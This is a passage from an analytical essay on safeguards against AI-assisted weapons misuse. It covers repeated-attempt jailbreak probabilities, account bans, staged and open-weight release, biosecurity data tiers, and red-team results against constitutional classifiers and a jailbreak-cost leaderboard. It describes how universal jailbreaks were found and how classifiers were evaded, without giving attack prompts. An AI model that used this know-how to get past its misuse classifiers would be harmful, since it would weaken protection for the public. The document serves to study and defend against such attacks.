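The calculation so far lets the attacker continue indefinitely. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, ends in a ban with chance *b*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The attacker may succeed on the first attempt, or on the second after surviving the first, and so on. Adding up these possibilities gives the chance of succeeding before a ban:

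*p* + (1 − *p* − *b*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *b*)²*p* + … = *p*/(*p* + *b*).

If *p* is still 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 1 in 100, the result is about 1 percent, so a person with one account will almost certainly lose it before getting an answer.

With 100 accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to 63 percent. Each account lasts about 99 attempts on average, so 100 accounts allow roughly 9,900 attempts, almost the same number that gave a 63 percent chance without bans. Bans force the attacker to use more accounts but don't make any single attempt less likely to work. Their value therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which identity checks can make more difficult.

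The developer could also ban people more readily. If *b* were 1 in 10, someone with 100 accounts would have only about a 9.5 percent chance. But the developer would probably also ban more people whose questions were harmless.

Many harmful projects would need more than one answer, which helps the developer. An attacker who needed 20 separate successes would lose about 2,000 accounts on average. A universal jailbreak would remove much of this protection.

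### Why real attempts are not independent

These figures, too, are only illustrative. They are based on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent of one another.

Some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Jones and colleagues therefore give each request its own probability of success, *pᵢ*, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). They find that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to succeed.

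The variation matters even if someone repeats a single request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chances of success as draws from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After a large number of attempts, *N*, on each request, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), much more slowly than (1 − *p*)ⁿ does.

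Taking α = 1 and β = 9,999 keeps the average chance at 1 in 10,000. The share of requests that have never succeeded is then β/(β + *N*), which gives these results:

| Attempts on one request | Chance of success if every request has the same *p* | Chance of success if *p* varies between requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 46,000 | 99% | 82% |
| 990,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Some requests get past the filter early, while others take far longer. Someone who keeps repeating one wording may therefore do worse than the simple formula predicts. Someone who tries a new wording each time, drawn from the same mix, matches the prediction, and someone who can recognize promising wordings does better.

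Attackers also learn from failed attempts and from each other. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that people who don't want to cause harm may find jailbreaks and share them with others who do. A shared jailbreak raises *p* for everyone who hears of it, so a thousand accounts that had been failing may all start to succeed on the same day. Developers learn too, so a run of suspicious requests makes a ban more likely, and a jailbreak they have noticed may not work the next day.

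Even *p* is uncertain, because it depends on what researchers count as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models. One kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0 percent when they searched the answers for keywords, but only 2.7 percent when another model graded the answers with detailed instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. Because some requests succeeded after an initial refusal, they suspect that safety training makes dangerous answers unlikely without reliably ruling them out. They want researchers to report the chance of failure over repeated attempts rather than relying on single ones.

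### What a developer can correct

The simple calculation keeps *p* and *b* fixed throughout the attack, but a developer can change both. If a classifier misses a kind of request today, the developer can tighten it tomorrow, and the new version will apply to all later requests. A journal can retract a paper, but it can't take back the copies readers already have.

A developer can also watch its users. A journal does not know which of its readers are trying to build a weapon, and a reader who fails to understand a method can study it in private for years. A person attacking a chatbot has to send every attempt to the developer, and each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attack, identify the account and repair the weakness.

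Clymer and colleagues develop this reply in a safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. They assume the attackers are novices working alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains its model to refuse, runs classifiers on requests and answers, and checks identities so that people it has banned can't easily return. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It adds each jailbreak it finds to the training data and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

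The developer in this example does not try to make success impossible. It tries to make success take longer than most attackers are willing to spend. To measure the delay, it pays a red team, a group of people who attack the safeguards with its permission, and records how much time they need to get a given number of answers. Banned members keep their accounts during the test, but the developer adds the time that replacing an account would have taken. Clymer and colleagues then adjust an attacker's chance of causing harm with this equation:

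*p*_after(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_before(*r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is the number of answers obtained, *Q* is the number of requests a person would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the number of days spent evading the safeguards to get those answers. The functions *p*_before and *p*_after give the chance of carrying out the attack after a given number of days, without and with safeguards respectively. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a person would ask five questions a day. Without safeguards, the questions take 20 days. If each answer also takes a day of evasion, the person needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer estimates how many people would give up by combining this delay with an estimate of how long people are willing to keep trying.

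The 99 percent chance of success after 46,000 attempts, calculated earlier, is alarming if the attacker can easily make them in a week. It matters less if they require hundreds of accounts and months of work, during which the developer keeps changing the filter. Delay may also help people working on countermeasures. One point from the National Academies workshop was that measures that only slow a bad outcome can still give them a head start.

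Clymer and colleagues also plan for the safeguards to fail. Their red team keeps attacking after the model's release and searches the internet for new jailbreaks, as real attackers would. If it finds the risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared and no defense worked against it. The one-month deadline was short enough, because novices needed time to carry out their projects and the risk took three months to pass the limit.

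That result depends heavily on invented numbers. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily. They also list assumptions, "some of which are false", including that different attackers' projects are independent. They think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

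The reply is also weaker for some harms than for others. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or can act within days. If one answer is enough, tightening the filter the next day helps no more than retracting a paper. The developer also has to notice the failure before fixing it. A jailbreak that the classifiers do not flag and its discoverer keeps secret could keep working for months.

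For slower projects that need many answers, the ability to correct mistakes is an advantage over publication. Glukhov and colleagues have doubts about filters but recommend similar measures, including access controls and user monitoring. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a developer should rely on the filter itself.

All these corrections require the developer to keep the model on its own servers. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without the developer's classifiers or account bans. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) call the release of weights "an irreversible act". They want restrictions on releasing systems that people could use to discover dangerous toxins, and cite the drug company's 40,000 molecules as a reason. They also want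 the American guidance on dual-use research to cover AI. A developer deciding whether to release weights is in much the same position as an editor deciding whether to publish, since neither can take the decision back.

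## The case for controlling the model's release and training data

Some people think the best counterpart to a dangerous manuscript is the model or its training data. A model's answers change from one request to the next, but its weights and training datasets are finished files, which a developer or laboratory can examine for months before deciding who may have a copy. Whoever controls the file makes one decision about it, as the editors of *Nature* and *Science* did with the H5N1 papers.

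### GPT-2's staged release

AI researchers argued about this in 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. That February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others online or produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, but released a technical paper and a model with about 8 percent as many parameters.

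OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It mentioned biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had debated publication for longer. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the phrase came from the cybersecurity practice of warning a vendor about a flaw before publishing it. It suited GPT-2 poorly because no software patch could stop readers from believing what they read. OpenAI could at most gain time for people to study the model, build detectors and get used to machine-written text.

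In May the lab chose a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each. It released a model with 345 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the first announcement. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected research partners. Before the May release, it considered how easily different users could produce coherent text with a model of that size, how soon others would build an equivalent, and whether anyone seemed to be misusing the smaller one.

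According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), one of the partners, a group at Cornell University, found that readers took GPT-2's articles for real news nearly as often as they did articles from the *New York Times*. By August OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use. That could mean that the fears were exaggerated, that the staged release had worked, or that OpenAI had no good way to see what people did with a model on their own computers.

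By then two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained a model as large as the withheld one and put it online. Neither had worked on language models before, they and their colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2*. They used computing provided by Google, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. They adapted the code for Grover, another group's model, and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's published description. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as the original.

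Cohen and Gokaslan argued that if two beginners could replicate GPT-2, many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay in releasing it gave little protection. They also thought the delay did harm, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text that such models had written. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Gokaslan complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was taking several months.

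Some opponents were less consistent. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he said the dangers were real and justified openness because defenders needed access to the tools.

The replication is good evidence that withholding weights achieves little if the developer has already published how to train the model, but weaker evidence against withholding in general. The students relied on OpenAI's paper and Grover's code, and OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce its results. Some participants at the World Health Organization's H5N1 meeting had made a similar objection to redaction. Training a leading model today also takes far more computing than two students could borrow, so fewer groups can copy one.

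By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other groups had published larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In August, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had already thought that the delay might be useful as a precedent, though it had done little good because the work was so easy to replicate.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) took up that precedent and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors could then report unflattering results without worrying that the developer would end their access. The board would also make staged release more like the oversight of dangerous biology research, in which people other than the researchers review the work before the public sees it.

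### Why released weights resemble a published paper

The last stage of GPT-2's release was open weights, the stage most like publication because the developer can't recall the copies. The developer's classifiers and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone with enough skill and computing power to train the model further can remove the refusals. If the developer later releases a safer version, an attacker can keep using the old one.

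Weights can also leak before the developer is ready to release them. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A staged release therefore needs good security as well as a schedule, because studying a system's effects on society can take months or years and a leak ends the stage immediately.

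A developer knows much less than a journal editor about what it is releasing. The H5N1 reviewers could read every line of the two manuscripts, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The developer has to infer from tests what the model might tell people, and the tests may miss dangerous answers. Releasing the weights permanently gives everyone all of the model's capabilities, including any that the testers never tried.

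This matters more as open models improve. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese developers, are some months behind the best closed ones. A company that keeps a model on its own servers should therefore expect an open model of similar ability, with no enforceable filter, to be available some months later. The company's restraint would delay access for longer only if the developers of open models held back too.

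Developers of specialized biology tools have not generally restricted access to them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools the analysts considered potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. If developers had weighed that potential before publishing, the more dangerous tools should have been harder to get.

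### Leaving dangerous data out

Since nobody can recall released weights, a developer may prefer to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of them from the start. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, took this approach. Their training data included about nine trillion base pairs, the paired units of DNA, from all domains of life. To leave out viruses that infect humans, they excluded the viruses of all eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

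Evo 2 consequently did poorly on tests about viruses that infect people, as Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. A protein model called ESM3 also became noticeably worse at virus-related tasks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. For models with open weights, this approach has an advantage over refusal training because it reduces the dangerous knowledge that anyone could extract. But later work partly restored what Evo 2's developers had left out, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering training data is not enough on its own.

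Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data earlier, before AI developers in general can get it. Anyone who wants to add a missing ability to an open model needs suitable data, so they argue that securing the data would make it less worrying to release models openly. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. The proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it:

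| Level | What the data would teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, crossing from animals to people and escaping detection, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, in virus families likely to infect humans |
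| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from families with human pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains |

The scale's only connection to laboratory biosafety levels is its name, which imitates theirs. Its upper levels are closer to the 2004 committee's list of experiments of concern. Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately drew on abilities similar to those that scientists and officials had come to worry about over decades of debate, but they asked what a model might learn from an experiment's results rather than what the experiment might produce.

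BDL-0 data would have no restrictions, and controls would become stricter at each higher level. For data that researchers can download, a provider could keep records of who used it, limit how much one person can take in a given period, or hide a mark in each copy so that officials could trace a leak. It could also plant realistic decoys that no legitimate project would need and treat any attempt to open one as a warning.

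For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favor trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved scientists run their own programs and can take out only results that have passed a risk check. If scientists train a model on highly hazardous data inside the system, its weights have to stay there too, because anyone who took them out could take much of what the model had learned from the data. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records, but not for very large AI training runs.

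The proposal concentrates on newly created data, so it would do little about data that is already public. It also places measurements of what a virus does in higher levels than its genetic sequence alone, on the assumption that the measurements contribute more to dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues say this assumption needs more testing. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generally work without the measurements, the levels will need revision.

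These levels are also less useful for chatbots than for specialized models. They cover collections of sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, whereas a chatbot learns much of its biology from textbooks, articles and websites. The developer could remove some of those texts, but many of the same passages help the chatbot answer a medical student's questions. A company that wants its chatbot to be good at biology will therefore still need to control its answers.

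### A release that waited for better filters

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can combine the two approaches by delaying release until its filters are good enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on November 30, 2026, that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required, and had pushed back some launches as a result.

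The pause is close to publication control because Anthropic held back whole models before the public could use them. But Anthropic did so because its per-query gatekeeping had a shortcoming. Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of someone using AI to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. If that is right, the same model may be too dangerous to release with one set of classifiers and acceptable with a better one.

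Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a separate decision that some news reports confused with the pause. The company wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, roughly how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company's existing models remain available.

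The training delay may do little to postpone dangerous abilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones them by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A release pause, by contrast, keeps the public, including any attackers, from using a model's capabilities while the company works on its filters, but it does not stop the model from becoming capable.

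Anthropic had done something similar earlier in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it judged the model too good at finding security flaws in software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable, to the public with stronger safeguards, though the US government restricted that model within days. It also made Mythos 5, a version without Fable's strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could still change Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model.

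### How much useful work these controls prevent

The main objection to release and data controls is that they are blunt. A filter can block one question about a virus and allow the next, but a developer that withholds a model also withholds its help with medicine, teaching and everything else. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in 2019, when it wrote that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control work on them without slowing the whole field.

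The overlap is a particular problem in biology. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants might spread well or escape immunity, and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Yet data about immune evasion falls into the top two biosecurity levels, so some of the data most useful for preparing vaccines would be among the hardest to obtain. Evo 2's exclusion was even broader, because it also covered viruses that infect only plants or animals.

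Supporters can reply that tiers and delays are much more selective than a ban. Bloomfield and colleagues propose keeping most biological data open and letting approved scientists work with the rest. They also want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing is so valuable then. Research partners could study the largest version of GPT-2 months before everyone else received it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can also publish results without code, or code without a trained model, and can share some tools only with other scientists.

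This is a good answer to the charge that such controls amount to prohibition, but some of the burden remains. Vaccine researchers do much of their work before an outbreak, when the exemption does not apply, so they would need approval and access to a secure system. Governments would have to pay for systems large enough to train AI models. A delayed release also makes a hospital wait for a better model because of a small class of questions that its doctors may never ask.

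A filter that worked would burden those users less, if the developer could make one. Anthropic can delay a model's release and rely on its classifiers afterwards. A developer that publishes its weights has to either use the blunter controls on release and training data or have almost none.

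## How well refusals and classifiers withstand sustained attack

Both sides of the argument about filtering depend on how much work it takes to get a forbidden answer out of a guarded model. That has to be measured, so developers and outside testers attack the safeguards and record how long they need. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results on several generations of the classifiers it uses against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The British government's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, have compared models that differ widely in their defenses.

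### The 2025 classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to screen requests to the model and another to screen its answers. At every token, the answer classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. The researchers added translated and reworded copies of the synthetic training examples so that the classifiers would not depend on particular phrasing. The written rules used to generate those examples also listed permitted subjects, which helped keep the classifiers from flagging ordinary chemistry.

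Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively participated. They knew its general design, and the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To earn the full amount, a participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. To be cautious, they report the total as more than 3,000 hours, and they warn that even this may be too high because the estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their time.

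None of the 113 reports that participants submitted passed the test. Nine contained answers to more than six questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required the full detail, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports. Participants did obtain dangerous information, but none found a single method that worked on every question. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest, so a different set of questions could have produced a noticeably different result.

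One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions, but only because a software error let participants read up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers reasonably did not count this against the classifier, though a real attacker would still have had the text.

The test also showed that the model's own refusals contributed little. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one with refusal training. Adding both classifiers reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. The 16 percent figure is low, probably because participants had altered their questions so much to get past the filters that even the model with no safety training often did not give the dangerous answer.

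### Two systems behind one set of results

The system that withstood those 3,000 hours refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, which is too much for a public chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore built another version, with classifiers based on a smaller model, more examples of harmless conversation and rules that covered only chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

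This version blocked more than 95 percent of a large set of automated attacks, while refusal training alone blocked 14 percent. But no one had spent thousands of hours looking for its weaknesses. The strong red-teaming result and the low refusal rate come from different systems, although they appear a few sentences apart in the paper's abstract. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules that participants had attacked, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, far less than 44 percent but more than four times 0.38 percent.

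Later attackers did better. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The company reported that four people got the model to answer all eight of the company's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In further paid testing of the same general design, Cunningham and colleagues counted four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The people who found these jailbreaks reported working an average of 27 hours.

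### The 2026 cascade

Anthropic's next design judged each answer together with its question, and the company then added the two-stage cascade. In the final version, the probe that screens all traffic passed about 5.5 percent of it to the more accurate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This works better than using either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

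Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half the usual detail:

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
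| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system. None got all eight answers in the required detail, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find.

The rate of 0.00505 is per thousand attempts, or one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. It measures how often someone discovers a method, and a method may keep working once found. Using this rate as the chance of success in the earlier calculation about repeated attempts would therefore be a mistake, because each attempt there produced at most one answer.

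The 3.5 percent figure compares the compute added by the new system with that added by the older design, not with the compute needed to run the model. If the older design added about 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new one adds less than 1 percent. Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000, by running the classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic. Some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous, so the false positive rate could be lower.

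The savings are large and well supported. The improvement in security is less certain, since it depends on a single discovery. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but testers would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between tests, which makes the comparison rougher.

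The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that gets answers to a majority of the questions, but in reporting the result they require answers to all eight. The attack that took 30 hours got answers to at least six, so it failed this stricter test but seems to meet their definition. Someone who had found it would have had much of the information the classifiers were supposed to block.

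The researchers also measured how two attacks that had worked against the older design affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice science questions. It fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. A novice who could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones would often be misled. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that does less damage to the model's abilities.

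A footnote in the same paper also limits what anyone can infer from a bounty program. During the program, no single jailbreak got the two-stage cascade that had no probe to answer every question. Experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version is a different system, so they might not succeed against it, but their success here shows that a result can depend heavily on who is attacking.

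### Differences between developers

The AI Security Institute employs such experts, and its latest published figures on the effort needed are from December 2025 and cover models released up to October of that year (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

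That is roughly a fortyfold increase, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. But the expert still needed only seven hours, less than a working day, and the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its researchers scored how often the model complied with forbidden requests. They caution that these scores do not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

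The progress was concentrated in biology and in particular companies' products. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and systems that were well defended against biological misuse were often much easier to break in other fields. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance. The institute concludes that how much effort a developer puts into defenses matters most.

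In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four companies' models under the same conditions and estimated how much money an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
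|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for an attack that worked in every field tested; $24 for cybersecurity alone |

These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it added real expertise. It withheld some attacks, and it describes the leaderboard as a minimum standard that cannot certify any model as secure. All the weaknesses it found belonged to known classes of attack that other developers already defended against.

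Anthropic's results therefore provide little evidence about what a determined person could get from the industry as a whole. Someone whom Claude refuses can try another company's model, and if any model will do, they face only the lowest price in the table. Better classifiers at one company will mostly stop people who use only that company's products or who need abilities that weaker models lack.

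### A jailbreak that testing missed

Testing before release can also miss an attack that matters afterward. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, outside participants had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute had made progress toward one during a brief period of testing. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model, a decision that AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes to a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the model returned the next day.

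Anthropic had by then built another classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The speed of the repair supports the argument for valuing a developer's ability to correct mistakes. But the 99 percent figure applies to a technique the company already knew about, and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

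The jailbreak may not have been universal. If so, the earlier test result was accurate but did not predict the problem. Officials were worried about something the test was not designed to count. When Anthropic restored access, it also published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity, which it was developing with partner organizations. A common scale would help because a jailbreak that assists with one narrow task is a very different problem from one that in effect removes the safeguards.

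Anthropic has updated the model twice since then. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The current version, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keeps safeguards in both fields. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused general releases of more capable models.

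### Slow and costly as a standard

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

Manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and the rating is useful if an alarm will bring someone within that time. For a chatbot, the hours in a red-teaming report are like the safe's rating and account monitoring is like the alarm, so thirty hours of resistance is short if nobody monitors the accounts.

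The published tests by Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues estimate how long attackers took, but they do not report how soon Anthropic would have noticed a real attacker doing the same thing. There is some reason to expect that it would notice early. Participants in the final test made about 114 attempts an hour, so someone working at that pace for 30 hours would have made about 3,400 attempts, many of which would probably have triggered a classifier. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that extend over many requests. But a careful attacker could make detection harder by working slowly or using several accounts.

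Cost deters some people more than others. The hypothetical novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case had less than $30,000 to spend, a limit well above FAR.AI's lower estimate of $14,000 for the two strongest models. A novice with that budget might not be able to find a jailbreak alone, but a well-funded group could pay someone who can.

Even when a single leak could matter, the standard makes sense if the leak is one answer from a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a person has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful participant. If a project required detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The researchers' own version also allows for partial answers and suggests that safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets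 by several orders of magnitude when there are many steps. They stress that the model is only an illustration, since real steps are not independent or equally difficult.

If a working jailbreak leaks, those steps are no longer independent, because the same method may succeed at nearly every one. The developer then has to find and block the jailbreak before people finish their projects with it. This still makes sense as a goal when the projects take months, provided someone reports the jailbreak or monitoring detects it.

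The standard fails against a skilled person who lacks only one piece of information. That person does not need a universal jailbreak and may be willing to spend a week on a single question, and correcting the filter after the model has answered is too late. For such information, the chance that the model ever gives the answer must be very low, and making the answer difficult to get is not enough. If tests cannot show that the chance is low, it is safer to leave the information out of the model or restrict who can use the model.

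The words "at scale" also fit some dangers better than others. Anthropic set out its aim while discussing cybersecurity, where the damage from a jailbreak often grows with the number of people who use it, so stopping an attack early prevents most of the harm. The words fit biological weapons less well, because a single successful user could cause severe harm.

The AI Security Institute makes a more modest case for delay. It argues that strong defenses on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", time for governments and others to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. On this view, delay can be worthwhile even if some attackers eventually succeed. But the institute also expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such model has good safeguards.

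## Whether withholding an answer keeps it from an attacker

Even a filter that never failed would prevent little harm if the people it stopped could get the same help elsewhere. Journal editors face the same problem when they decide whether to withhold a paper's details, as the debate over redacting the H5N1 papers showed.

Researchers can directly test part of this question for an AI model by giving some people the model and others only the internet, setting everyone the same tasks and comparing the results. The difference in results is the model's uplift. If uplift is close to zero, a refusal withholds little that a search engine would not supply. A refusal could matter if uplift is large and the person can't turn to another model that answers.

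### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long task, either with models or without. The tasks came from eight sets, several of them about viruses, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. People working without models could still search the web.

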